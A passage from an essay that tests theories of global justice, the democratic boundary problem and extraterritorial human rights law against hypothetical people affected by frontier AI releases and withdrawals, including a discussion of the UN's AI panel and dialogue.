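Sahebi and Formosa's distinction between global justice and safety fits Emeka's case badly. They treat lack of access to AI mainly as a problem of justice for poorer countries, and harm from heavy use, such as the cumulative effect of models' false statements, mainly as a problem of safety for richer ones. They also count the deliberate use of AI against people in poorer countries as an injustice. But Emeka could die in a pandemic without ever having used AI, and his claim to safety is also a claim of justice.

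Universal theories also have to deal with disagreement about values. Some critics of Nussbaum say that her list reflects the outlook of educated Westerners. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025), Coeckelbergh notes that cultures differ, for example, in how much weight they give individual privacy. He treats capabilities as a possible minimum that each culture could interpret in its own way. If moral agreement fails, he suggests that states could still accept a few common rules because all of them would be worse off without any. That could work for pandemics, since a rule that protects people in A will often protect Emeka as well. It would do much less for his claim to share the benefits, because his country has little to offer in return.

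### Several grounds at once

The theories so far mostly look for the one fact that makes duties of justice apply. Risse (2012), in *A Précis of On Global Justice*, gives up that search. He argues that there are several grounds, some of which depend on relations while others do not, and that each has its own principle. He discusses five and allows that there may be more:

- **Sharing a state:** members owe one another equal basic liberties, fair opportunities and something like Rawls's difference principle.
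- **Common humanity:** everyone must have enough of what human rights protect to lead a distinctively human life.
- **Common ownership of the earth:** everyone must be able to meet their basic needs from its land and resources, or live under a system of property that lets them do so.
- **Belonging to the global order:** everyone must have enough for the human rights that come with membership of a world of states and international organisations.
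- **Trade:** no country may gain at the expense of the people involved, for instance by relying on violations of their human rights.

Common ownership of the earth is the least familiar of these grounds. Risse imagines that the population of the United States has shrunk to two people, who keep everyone else out with electronic equipment. Most readers will think the two should let others in, and he takes this as a sign that no group can have an unlimited right to a part of the earth. He does not extend the argument to AI, but common ownership might support a claim to some of the income from the minerals in AI chips, which are natural resources even though a model is not.

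The trade principle seems well suited to data workers. Risse says that badly paid workers have a complaint unless they accepted the arrangement voluntarily. But people disagree about whether a Kenyan labeller who had no other job available accepted hers voluntarily, so the principle doesn't settle her case.

Laura Valentini also rejects the choice between statism and cosmopolitanism, but she keeps Blake's focus on coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that coercion takes different forms at the global level and that each form calls for its own principles. Like a defender of Blake, she could say that if A's government cuts off Dev's hospital, it owes him a justification but not economic equality. Moellendorf similarly thinks that a state requires equal citizenship while the global economy requires only reciprocity. Valentini's approach explains Dev's complaint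 against A's government better than it explains Emeka's claim to safety. A developer that carelessly exposes Emeka to a disease does not coerce him in the ordinary sense, so Valentini would need a broad definition of coercion or a second ground for the duty.

A pluralist can add the second ground. The table below shows one way to match claims about AI to grounds, using Risse's grounds and those from earlier sections.

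| Claim | Possible ground | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from dangerous models | Exposure to an inescapable effect | All five people |
| Essential help that AI can provide | Common humanity | Anyone who lacks the essentials |
| Notice before a model is withdrawn | Dependence | Dev |
| A fair return for work | Trade | Data workers in any country |
| A limit on economic inequality | Sharing a state | Ana and Ben, Carla less clearly |
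| An equal vote on A's laws | Membership of A's political community | Ana and Carla, with Ben's case in dispute |

The table makes it easier to disagree about one claim at a time. Caney would ground the limit on economic inequality in common humanity and extend it to all five people, but he could do so without changing the other rows. Someone who thinks Ben should have a vote after living in A for ten years need not change anything about safety or trade.

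### When the claims conflict

A common complaint about pluralism is that it lists considerations but gives no way to resolve conflicts between them. Risse partly answers this by ranking the duties of states. In his ranking, a state should first secure an adequate set of basic liberties for its own people. Second, it should do what it can, within limits, to ensure that people everywhere have their human rights and can meet their basic needs. Third, it should perfect liberties at home. It should attend to equal opportunity and the difference principle last.

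Many governments would dislike the consequences of this ranking. Suppose A could spend the same money on reducing domestic inequality in income from AI or on helping poorer countries prepare for an AI-assisted pandemic. If A's citizens already have adequate liberties, helping the poorer countries comes first. A also could not defend a release that endangered Emeka's life by saying that the profits would go to the poorest people in A.

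But Risse says the order reflects his own considered judgement, and another pluralist could put fellow citizens higher. He also assumes that a world of many states could satisfy all the principles at once, which makes the ranking less troubling than it would be if some duties had to go permanently unmet. And he ranks the duties of states, so the ranking is less useful to a company trying to work out what it owes to whom.

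The ranking cannot settle a conflict between two claims at the same level. Suppose a model can help doctors design treatments but can also help an attacker design a virus. If the developer publishes the weights, clinics in poor countries can run the model without paying for it or relying on anyone, but the attacker can run it too. The patients whom the treatments would save and the people whom the virus might kill both appeal to their human rights. Because both claims have the same ground, the choice between them depends on how many people are at risk, how likely the harm is and whether another arrangement would protect both groups.

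Often there is one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that when a technology is dangerous to share, its makers can provide its benefits through tools and services instead. The developer could keep the weights and let clinics use the model online, while checking who uses it and what they ask for. The clinics would then rely on the developer, so it would owe them notice and fair terms, as it does Dev's hospital. This new duty would be a far smaller burden than the harm of a pandemic.

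Theories with a single ground also face this problem. If being human is the only thing that matters, the patients and the potential victims are equally human, so someone still has to weigh their claims. Pluralism adds a reason to refuse some exchanges, such as trading foreigners' safety for citizens' relative shares, provided that the pluralist has argued for an order of priority and not just a list.

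## Who should have a say over frontier AI

Even if A's developer gave Emeka all the protection it owed him, he might still have no say in whether it released the model. Democratic theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who should take part in which decisions.

### Fair treatment without a seat

People often have a claim to fair treatment by a body that they have no right to join, and a strong interest in a decision does not always give them a right to help make it. David Miller gives two examples in Bowman's *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022). A hiring committee must judge every applicant on merit, but the applicants may not sit on it. Employees of companies competing for a government contract may have a lot of money at stake, but they should play no part in awarding it.

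Miller considers two reasons why it might sometimes do so. One is that taking part makes a decision more likely to serve a person's interests. He replies that this depends on how the body works, because a newly included minority may lose every vote, and the majority may even harden its position in response. The other reason is that nobody may impose a decision on people without first letting them dispute it. Miller doubts this too, because he thinks people can usually demand only that the decision-makers duly consider their interests, and in some cases consult them.

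Emeka's position differs from the job applicant's. Applicants accept merit as the standard for hiring, and members of a hiring committee don't usually profit from choosing the wrong person. But there is no agreed standard for how much medical progress would justify a given risk of a pandemic, and the developer earns money from a release while Emeka bears part of the risk. He therefore has good reason to doubt that the developer will weigh his interests impartially. This doesn't yet entitle him to a vote, because an independent regulator might satisfy him if he had some influence over what it had to consider.

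### Affected by a decision or bound by a rule

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. According to Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle*, the idea goes back to the Justinian Code of Roman law, and many people credit the political scientist Robert Dahl with its modern form. In 1970 Dahl called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also reported a Latin American friend's half-serious remark that his people should take part in American elections because the results affected them so much.

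Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by a rule, and no one else, should have a say in it. Being bound can mean that the law applies to a person or that institutions can force them to obey. Both are true of most residents of a state. Miller attributes the principle's appeal to the risk of domination, which a vote gives some protection against.

Versions of the all-affected principle differ in how likely an effect must be to give someone a say. The table applies them and the all-subjected principle to the earlier hypothetical release, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic.

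| Version | Who has a say in whether A allows the release |
|---|---|
| Actually affected | Anyone whose life the release does in fact change |
| Probably affected | Users such as Ana, Ben and Carla, and Dev if his hospital will rely on the model |
| Possibly affected | Everyone, including Emeka |
| Bound by A's laws | Ana and Ben, but mostly not Carla, and not Dev or Emeka |

The "probably" version leaves out Emeka, who could die, and includes people who will use the model to write emails. The last row does not match existing electorates either, since it includes Ben, whom most states would not let vote in national elections, and casts doubt on Carla's vote.

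The all-subjected principle also fits Dev's case badly. If A's government orders the developer to cut off his hospital, the order binds the developer but not Dev. Under the principle, he therefore has no claim to a say in a rule that could end his treatment. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, argues more generally that the all-subjected principle suits the old project of making states democratic, but by definition leaves out every problem that arises because people in different states depend on one another.

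The principle also does not reliably keep electorates small. Robert Goodin points out that states now criminalize terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur, which formally subjects almost everyone to several countries' laws. Miller answers that a law someone might hypothetically break does not shape their life the way their own country's laws do. He thinks states should stop legislating for outsiders when they do not need to, and leave such matters to agreements between states. That answer works for criminal law, but A cannot keep a pandemic within its borders by repealing a law.

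### Goodin's worldwide electorate

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Goodin starts from a problem with giving a vote to everyone a decision actually affects. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who votes, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until the vote was over.

Giving a say only to the people whom the proposals under discussion would affect lets whoever chooses the proposals also choose the voters. If A's government asked only whether to release the model in June or July, the choice would hardly affect Emeka. But an option nobody had proposed, such as not releasing it at all, might matter to him a great deal.

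Goodin restates his solution in *Democratically Binding* (2011), which is to include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. "Probably" excludes fewer people here than in the table. A's developer is unlikely to start a pandemic with its planned release, but it could conceivably decide to publish a much more dangerous model without safeguards, and that would probably affect Emeka. The same is true of almost everyone and almost every important decision, so the principle naturally leads to a single worldwide electorate that votes on everything.

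Goodin thinks that including too many people does little damage. He argues that if people vote according to their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and so make no difference to the outcome. But random votes cancel out only on average. Suppose that 10,000 patients all vote to keep a model running and a billion people with no stake vote by tossing a coin. Chance alone would typically give one side a lead of about 32,000 among the billion. The patients would win about 62% of the time, whereas they would always win if they voted alone. Real voters with nothing at stake may do worse than toss coins by following a party or a prejudice, and Goodin concedes that such votes would be a problem.

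Goodin also accepts that existing states and the variety of languages stand in the way of a world electorate. People's limited sympathy for distant strangers might even make it wrong to aim for one now. His argument is better read as a test of the principle than as a plan. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees with him that his expansive reading is the only coherent one, but treats this as a reason to doubt the principle. Philosophers wanted the principle to show where the boundaries of a democratic unit should lie, and it cannot do so if it includes everyone in every decision.

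### A threshold of basic rights

In *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, Gould (2024) bases ordinary democracy on common activities. The members of a state or a company pursue shared goals, and each should have an equal right to help decide them so that none dominates the others. She reserves the all-affected principle for outsiders, who gain a right to "democratic input" when a decision would seriously affect their ability to realise their basic human rights.

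Gould thinks decision-makers have to hear from distant people, not just imagine what they need. Depending on the case, this could mean giving them a public forum, a place in the discussions or full participation. Outsiders should have full rights to participate or be represented in some cases where a decision would affect them more than it affects the people making it.

For catastrophic risks from AI, this threshold excludes hardly anyone, because a pandemic threatens everyone's basic rights. It does exclude many decisions, though. Emeka would have no claim to input on the price of a subscription or the design of an app, but he would have one on the release of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Dev and other patients in his position would have a claim to input on when the developer withdraws the model his hospital uses, but Emeka would not.

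The threshold leaves open how likely the effect on someone's rights must be, and somebody has to judge whether a decision crosses it. Gould raises a similar difficulty about deciding who is affected. People would first have to decide who makes that decision, and existing powers could turn the process to their advantage. A frontier AI developer could do this because it holds the test results that show how dangerous its model is. It could keep Emeka out of the discussion by reporting that the model posed no danger that needed discussing. A right to input therefore requires that someone independent of the developer can see the results.

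### Influence other than a vote

Goodin's conclusion looks absurd partly because he thinks of a say as an equal vote. Warren argues that it no longer looks absurd if people have a stronger claim to a say the more a decision affects their essential interests, and if they can have influence in ways other than voting. They can speak in public debates, form associations, protest, go to court or have an advocacy group represent them. Fung and Gray add a passive form of influence, in which the law requires decision-makers to review how a decision would affect other people.

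Fung and Gray illustrate the need for such channels with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries benefit, but others get worse storms and have no democratic way to influence him. One of them sends soldiers to stop him. Even if the United States governed itself well and its people supported the project, people elsewhere would still have no say. A frontier release raises the same problem when the developer and the voters of A are content with it but Emeka isn't.

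Giving people influence in proportion to what they have at stake, which seems fair, requires somebody to measure the stakes. Suppose that retiring an old model would delay treatment for 10,000 patients but make the service slightly faster for a million casual users. If everyone has one vote and follows their own interests, the patients lose by 100 to 1. If each patient's vote counts 200 times as much as a user's, the patients win by 2 to 1, but at a weight of 50 they lose again. Whoever sets the weight largely decides the outcome, so the method moves the dispute to the choice of weight.

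Less exact arrangements avoid some of this trouble. Schools consult parents more than other residents without calculating how much more each parent has at stake. A developer could likewise consult the hospitals that depend on a model separately from its casual users.

Influence without a vote is easy to ignore, which is a serious weakness. A developer can hold a hearing and still release the model on the date it had already chosen. But a vote does not always solve this problem, since Emeka's single vote among billions would also change nothing. It matters more whether anything happens when people object. Emeka's objection would carry more weight if the developer had to answer it in writing, and more still if a regulator could delay the release until the answer was good enough.

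### The case for a bounded electorate

Miller thinks theorists have focused too much on who votes. He separates a body's constituency (who takes part), its domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and its scope (which subjects it may decide). When these do not match, people can change any of them. For example, if A's decisions endanger Emeka, he could get a vote in A. Or A could lose the right to decide alone on worldwide risks. A's electorate would then stay the same, and a different body would take over that subject.

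He defends bounded electorates by appealing to what democracy needs to work. Political equality requires members to have roughly equal chances to influence results. In a single vote the minority usually gets nothing, but over many decisions each person can expect to win fairly often, unless the same majority always wins. This favours a stable group whose interests overlap across many subjects. Democracy also needs solidarity, because people must obey laws they voted against and hesitate to impose laws that others would find unbearable. Existing states often meet these conditions, although their borders are largely accidents of history.

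These are good reasons not to let the whole world vote on A's schools and taxes. If 8 billion people joined A's electorate, its citizens could lose every vote about their own towns to people who will never visit those towns. The reasons are much weaker against a body that deals only with dangerous models, because its members would not need to share a whole political life.

Miller could reply that a body that decides on only one subject gives the losers fewer chances to win later. If some countries always want faster releases and others always want slower ones, one side may lose every time. Rules that protect both sides would help, such as requiring a large majority to forbid a release and guaranteeing a hearing to any state that objects. With such rules, the body would need less solidarity than a national parliament, but still enough for states to follow decisions they disliked.

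### Making rules, carrying them out and checking them

How much say people should have may also depend on what an international body does. Some bodies make laws or policies, some implement them and others monitor compliance. Erman (2018), in *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argues that theorists have neglected these differences, and develops five principles of legitimacy whose demands vary with a body's function.

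A hypothetical AI treaty illustrates the appeal of dividing oversight among several bodies. An assembly sets the maximum risk allowed for a model release. An inspectorate tests models against that limit, and a separate monitor reports whether the inspectorate and the states are meeting their obligations.

Ordinary people have their strongest claim to a say in the assembly, because experts cannot settle how much danger is worth accepting for a given benefit. A panel of scientists could be fit to report the evidence but have no right to make that choice. The inspectors mainly need technical skill and a mandate to apply the assembly's rules. If the public voted on whether each model had passed, a popular company could get a dangerous model approved. The monitor needs to be independent of the inspectorate and the governments, since neither can reliably judge its own conduct.

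The functions are harder to separate in practice because researchers still disagree about how to test for many dangers from AI. An inspector who decides which tests are good enough is also partly deciding how much risk to allow. If the assembly's limit were vague, the inspectorate would in effect make most of the rules, and people would have a claim to more influence over it than over a body that only inspects.

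### Why companies cannot supply the missing authority

Since 2022, Erman and Markus Furendal have applied this kind of theory to AI. AI companies often talk about "democratising" the technology, by which they mean making it easier to use. Ben's cheap subscription lets him use the model but gives him no control over it. Erman and Furendal focus on control in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, where their argument covers what people should control, who should have that control and how they should exercise it.

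Erman and Furendal think people should control the goals of AI governance as well as the means. Much of the debate starts from a bad outcome, such as bias or human extinction, and looks for a mechanism to prevent it. Erman and Furendal object that this treats governance as carrying out a fixed agenda and overlooks who influenced that agenda. An agency might be excellent at preventing pandemics, for example, even though nobody in Emeka's country had any part in deciding that pandemics should come before jobs or access to medicine.

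They hold that the people AI affects should choose these goals together, on equal terms, either directly or through representatives. In a paper with Tallberg and others, they distinguish access to power from its exercise. Access requires participation and political equality, while exercise requires that decisions be carried out effectively and openly, with someone accountable for them. Publishing detailed safety reports improves how a developer exercises power, but it does not give anyone access to that power.

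Erman and Furendal examine three kinds of authority that non-state organisations can have. Epistemic authority comes from being a trusted judge of knowledge, market authority from economic power, and moral authority from pursuing widely accepted moral goals. AI companies have the first two. OpenAI, for instance, publishes research that regulators rely on, and it lobbied lawmakers while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act.

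None of this makes a company what they call a democratic agent, one that decides for other people because those people have authorised it. Authorisation can be direct, as when EU citizens elect their parliament, or indirect, as when an elected body delegates a task. Under the Geneva Conventions, states have mandated the International Committee of the Red Cross to monitor whether they follow the laws of war. States usually give such tasks to civil society organisations rather than companies, and no one has given AI companies a comparable mandate.

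Companies can still be "agents of democracy" by strengthening values such as openness and accountability in their own decisions. Erman and Furendal think this could make later democratisation easier, unless the company is only trying to improve its reputation.

A company might respond by asking a random sample of the world's people about each release and promising to follow the answer. That would be better than asking nobody, but the company's authority would still come from owning the model. It would choose the questions, and it could drop the promise when following an answer became expensive.

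The argument also raises a problem for governments. A's parliament has a mandate from Ana and Carla but not from Emeka, so its regulation of the developer can be democratic for A without making global AI governance democratic. International bodies have a similar problem. If authority passes from citizens through their government to an international body, it does so only where the government really answers to its citizens, so Emeka gains little from a seat held by a dictator.

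### Who takes part at the United Nations

*UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 of the 193 member states (61%), mostly in the Global South, had no representation in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. The figure dates from before the UN created its own AI bodies, and it counts membership, not influence.

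The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, established two bodies, both limited to non-military AI. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are recommended by the Secretary-General after an open call and appointed by the Assembly for three years. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups.

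| Body | Who sits | Who chooses or votes | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts | The Secretary-General recommends and the Assembly appoints | The content of an annual report and shorter briefs, which may not prescribe policy |
| Global Dialogue | Governments and other interested groups | Two co-chairs, whom the Assembly's president appoints, choose the main topics | Nothing binding; the co-chairs write a summary |
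| General Assembly | 193 states | One vote for each state | Whether the two bodies continue; it cannot bind states to AI rules |

The Panel's membership is far more widely spread across countries than the industry. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The article also reports the Panel's estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. AP (2026) reports that the United States and China have two members each. They therefore have 90% of that computing power and 10% of the seats, though the seats give members no authority over the computers.

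The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The US representative called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She also objected to how the UN had chosen the members and to the influence of authoritarian governments. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for those countries to be fairly included in shaping the future of AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

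The worry about authoritarian governments is reasonable, since they have the same vote in the Assembly as elected ones. But it would be a stronger objection to the Assembly writing binding rules than to it appointing scientists who can only write reports. On Erman's approach, the Panel needs to be independent more than it needs to represent the world's population.

It is less clear whether the Panel is independent enough. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found that the Panel had named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not published the amounts, any conditions or its members' individual interests. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. They also criticise the Panel's July 2026 report for relying heavily on evidence from developers while warning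 about developers assessing their own systems. Adding members from poor countries would not solve that problem, because the Panel's members have no power to make a developer hand over its tests.

The Dialogue gives governments a more direct say, but it lasts at most two days a year, first in Geneva in 2026 and then in New York in 2027. If all 193 governments spoke for five minutes each, they would fill two eight-hour days, leaving no time for hospitals, unions or companies. Travel costs also make it harder for poor countries to take part, and the Assembly only encourages donors to help. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which would not be rules but could influence later ones.

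Support for the UN's role has become more divided. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee approved a draft on AI governance that Russia had introduced, by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, and both the United States and the European Union objected. The EU had supported the Panel in February, so its objection need not mean it opposes including poorer countries. The committee's vote is not the Assembly's final decision. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue during a review in the session beginning in September 2027.

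Emeka's government can speak at the Dialogue and vote in that review, but it cannot use either body to delay a release by A's developer. More seats on the Panel would not change this, but A's parliament could do so alone. It could require developers to show their test results to foreign governments and answer those governments' objections before a high-risk release, and let a regulator postpone the release if the answers were inadequate. Emeka would still have no vote in A, and his influence would depend on whether his own government listened to him.

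## How the law treats harm across borders

Emeka has no vote in A, but he might be able to take A to court. Human rights treaties might help him because they mostly protect people whatever their nationality, though they bind states, not companies. The UN asks businesses to respect human rights, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* points out that this does not create a legal obligation. Emeka would therefore have to complain that A had failed to control its developer.

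A's lawyers would reply that Emeka is outside A's jurisdiction. In human rights law, jurisdiction is the link between a state and a person that makes the state's duties apply. Most human rights treaties give rights only to people within a state's jurisdiction, so a court that finds no link never asks whether A was careless. Ana and Ben have the link because they live in A. Courts disagree about what could create that link for people abroad.

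### Soldiers, prisoners and passports

*Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (European Court of Human Rights, 2024) sets out two main ways a state can have jurisdiction outside its territory. One is effective control over an area, usually through military action. The other is control over a person by the state's agents, as when soldiers abroad take a prisoner. The second also covers some isolated acts of violence at close range, such as a targeted killing.

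The line between these cases and others can look arbitrary. In *Banković* (2001), the court found no jurisdiction over people whom NATO bombs had killed or injured in Belgrade. A decade later, in a case about British soldiers in Iraq, Judge Giovanni Bonello imagined a soldier shooting two Iraqis in the same street, one before arresting him and the other after. He saw no good reason for a rule that protected only the second man.

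In deciding whom a state must protect, European human rights law follows the territorial criterion much more closely than the citizenship criterion. In *H.F. and Others v. France* (2022), families asked France to bring home French women and children from camps in Syria. The court held that their nationality did not put them within France's jurisdiction for a complaint about ill-treatment in the camps. It did find jurisdiction for the right to enter one's own country, but only because of additional facts, including that the women and children could not leave without French help. Carla's citizenship alone would therefore probably not oblige A to protect her abroad, while Ben has a claim simply because he lives in A.

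Legal proceedings can also create a link. If A's prosecutors opened an investigation into deaths that its developer's model had caused abroad, that alone might oblige A to investigate the deaths properly. Emeka's relatives might then learn why he died, but the duty would arise too late to protect him. The rule could also make A reluctant to open an investigation, although the court says that special features of a case can create the link even without an investigation.

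### Control without contact

Lawyers who favour a functional approach think a state can control someone's situation without touching them. They are discussing when treaties apply, which is a different question from the Kantian one about why people should share a state. In 2013 Yuval Shany proposed that human rights duties should apply where a state's conduct could affect a person's rights in a direct, significant and foreseeable way, or where the state had a special legal relationship with that person. His approach treats a state's power to affect people as a reason for duties, but because the effect must be direct, significant and foreseeable, the state is not responsible for everyone it could conceivably help.

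Violeta Moreno-Lax offers a different version in *The Architecture of Functional Jurisdiction* (2020). Her main example is a case in which she represented the applicants. In November 2017, a dinghy carrying about 150 people from Libya began to sink. The rescue centre in Rome received the distress signal and alerted nearby ships, including a Libyan coastguard vessel that Italy had donated. According to survivors, the Libyan crew beat people in the water with ropes. Two of the applicants ended up in a Libyan camp, where they were abused for over a month.

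Italy had funded, equipped and trained the Libyan coastguard as part of a plan to reduce migration, but Italian officials had not captured anyone themselves. Moreno-Lax calls this "contactless control". In her view, a state has jurisdiction when its use of public powers, through a policy or an operation, determines what happens to people. She distinguishes such planned operations from chance encounters. The European Court rejected the case in 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

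Her model fits Dev's case well in one situation, where A's government orders the developer to cut off his hospital. The order would be a use of public power and would largely determine whether he received treatment. Emeka's case is harder, because a licence for a dangerous release would be an act of public power but would not determine what happened to him. An attacker would still have to use the AI model and might fail. If A had no licensing law at all, Emeka would have to argue that leaving developers alone was itself a policy. I think it sometimes is, for instance when a government has considered the danger and rejected a law against it, but calling that policy an operation uses the term very broadly.

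The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, deals with private companies more explicitly. In General Comment No. 36, on the right to life, it tells states to regulate activities on their territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" impact on the lives of people elsewhere, including the activities of companies based there. General comments are influential interpretations, but they are not binding. In 2017, the Committee rejected a complaint that Canada had failed to control two companies building homes in an Israeli settlement, because it found the link between Canada's duties and the alleged violations too weak.

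The "foreseeable" requirement should not be a great obstacle for Emeka, since several developers have already added safeguards against biological misuse. The "direct" requirement is more of a problem. If it means that no other person's choice may come between the release and the death, almost no misuse of a model would count. It could also mean that the chain of events must be short and easy to trace, which would cover a model that gave an attacker the decisive instructions.

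### Control over the source of the harm

Another approach bases jurisdiction on the state's control over the activity that causes the harm, rather than over the victim. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights adopted it in its advisory opinion *The Environment and Human Rights* (2017), after Colombia asked about states' obligations beyond their borders (Papantoniou 2018). The court concluded that people abroad come under the jurisdiction of the state where the damage starts if an act in that state's territory is causally linked to the violation of their rights, because that state is the one in a position to prevent the damage.

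The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child applied this test to climate change in *Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021), one of five parallel complaints that 16 children from several countries brought against different states. For each state to have jurisdiction, the Committee required the following:

- The state had effective control over the source of the emissions.
- The state's acts or omissions had a causal link to the harm.
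- The state could reasonably have foreseen the harm when it acted or failed to act.
- The harm was "significant", which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious.

Argentina met the first condition because it could regulate emissions and enforce its rules. It had known about the dangers for decades. The Committee also held that Argentina was responsible for its own share, however many others polluted. The children still lost because they had not first tried the Argentine courts.

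These conditions suit frontier AI in some ways. A can regulate its developer at least as easily as Argentina can regulate its farms, factories and cars, so it controls the source. A second developer's similar model would not excuse A. But in accepting the children as victims, the Committee relied on the asthma, malaria and heatwaves that had already affected them. Emeka wants protection before anything has happened to him. A body that demanded evidence of existing harm could hear his relatives' complaint after a pandemic, but perhaps not his own complaint before the release.

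### The European refusal

In *Duarte Agostinho*, six young people in Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights that emissions from Portugal and 32 other states were exposing them to heatwaves and wildfires. The court accepted that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territories, that those emissions affect people abroad who have no say in the matter, and that climate change is an existential problem. But it found that only Portugal had jurisdiction, and it rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not used the Portuguese courts.

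The applicants argued that a state should have jurisdiction when it controls people's interests, such as their lives and health. The court replied that the state must control the people themselves, except under its case law on intentional killings by state agents. Otherwise, the court said, almost anyone in the world harmed by climate change could bring a claim against any state party to the Convention, and no state could predict how far its duties went. The court said that the Inter-American opinion and *Sacchi* relied on a different idea of jurisdiction.

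A commentary published on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, calls it odd that international law can treat the emissions as harmful conduct by a state while the victims abroad cannot hold that state to its human rights duties.

If A were a European state, its lawyers would quote this decision against Emeka. His lawyers could reply that AI differs from climate change in some ways. The court stressed that emissions come from ordinary activities such as heating, farming and transport, and can't be traced to a few dangerous installations. Frontier models come from a few companies, and each release is a decision that a regulator can identify. The court also limited its decision to climate change, and left open how it would treat more localised environmental harm across a border.

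These differences address the court's worry about where the harm starts, but not its worry about where the harm ends, because a pandemic could reach as many people as climate change does. They also don't give A control over Emeka himself. He would probably lose unless the court changed its basic test.

The court said its decision would leave no gap in protection because each state has its own duty to reduce its emissions, whatever others do. That reasoning is harder to apply to AI. It makes some sense for the climate, since every state produces emissions and can be answerable to its own residents for them. But Emeka's government has no frontier developer to regulate, so nobody would answer to him for the release.

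The more generous rulings might not help Emeka either, because they bind few of the states that matter most. The United States and China produce most of the notable models, and both have largely avoided the treaties under which he has the best arguments. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights or the Convention on the Rights of the Child. It has ratified the Covenant but denies that the treaty applies to people outside American territory. China has ratified the children's convention but not the Covenant.

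### What the American Constitution offers foreigners

American courts have also moved between functional and formal tests. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), foreign prisoners at the American base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, asked a court to review their detention. The US government argued that the constitutional right to such a review did not apply because Cuba was sovereign there. The United States had complete control over the base, however, and the Supreme Court ruled for the prisoners by five votes to four. It considered their citizenship and status, how the government had determined that status, where it had captured and held them, and how difficult a review would be in practice.

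Congress gave money to groups fighting HIV abroad on condition that they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The US Supreme Court ruled that this condition violated American groups' freedom of speech, but in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) it refused, by five votes to three, to extend the same protection to their foreign affiliates. The majority said that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution, while recognising *Boumediene* as an exception for places under complete American control. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the court's earlier decisions did not support such a sweeping rule.

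If A were the United States, the 2020 decision would hurt Dev more than Emeka. Dev could not use the Constitution to challenge a government order that cut off his hospital, though the developer could. Emeka wants the government to protect him from a private company, and the Constitution does not generally give even Ana a right to such protection. Congress could still pass a law to help either of them, because the court decided only which foreigners the Constitution protects.

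### The duty one state owes another

Emeka's government could make a different argument under international law. Customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, requires a state to take reasonable care, known as due diligence, to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other states. In an early case, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged farms in Washington State, and in 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter. A state that takes reasonable care has met its duty even if an accident still happens.

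In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied this duty to climate change in an advisory opinion. It said all states must use the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so can be responsible even if many others contributed to the damage. Compensation requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the injury. The court did not settle when someone abroad falls within a state's jurisdiction under a human rights treaty.

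This duty avoids the problem that defeated the young people in Portugal. A owes it to Emeka's state rather than to Emeka, so nobody has to show that A controls him. The European Court of Human Rights relied on this difference when it refused to draw conclusions about human rights from the rules on transboundary harm. Those rules assume that the activity falls within one state's jurisdiction and its effects within another's.

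So Emeka again depends on his own government, which may prefer to keep A's investment. His government also needs a court that can hear the case, and the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its authority in some way.

The duty is also hard to apply to AI because the 2001 rules on prevention, written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, cover only harm caused through an activity's physical consequences. Fumes from a smelter clearly qualify, but software that gives an attacker instructions for making a virus does not physically cause the disease, at least not in the same way. An older principle may fit better. In 1949 the International Court of Justice said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. If A knew that criminals were using a model on servers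 in A to attack foreign hospitals and did nothing, this principle would give those hospitals' governments a good argument. It would help them much less before A knew of any attack.

### Is there already a duty to regulate AI?

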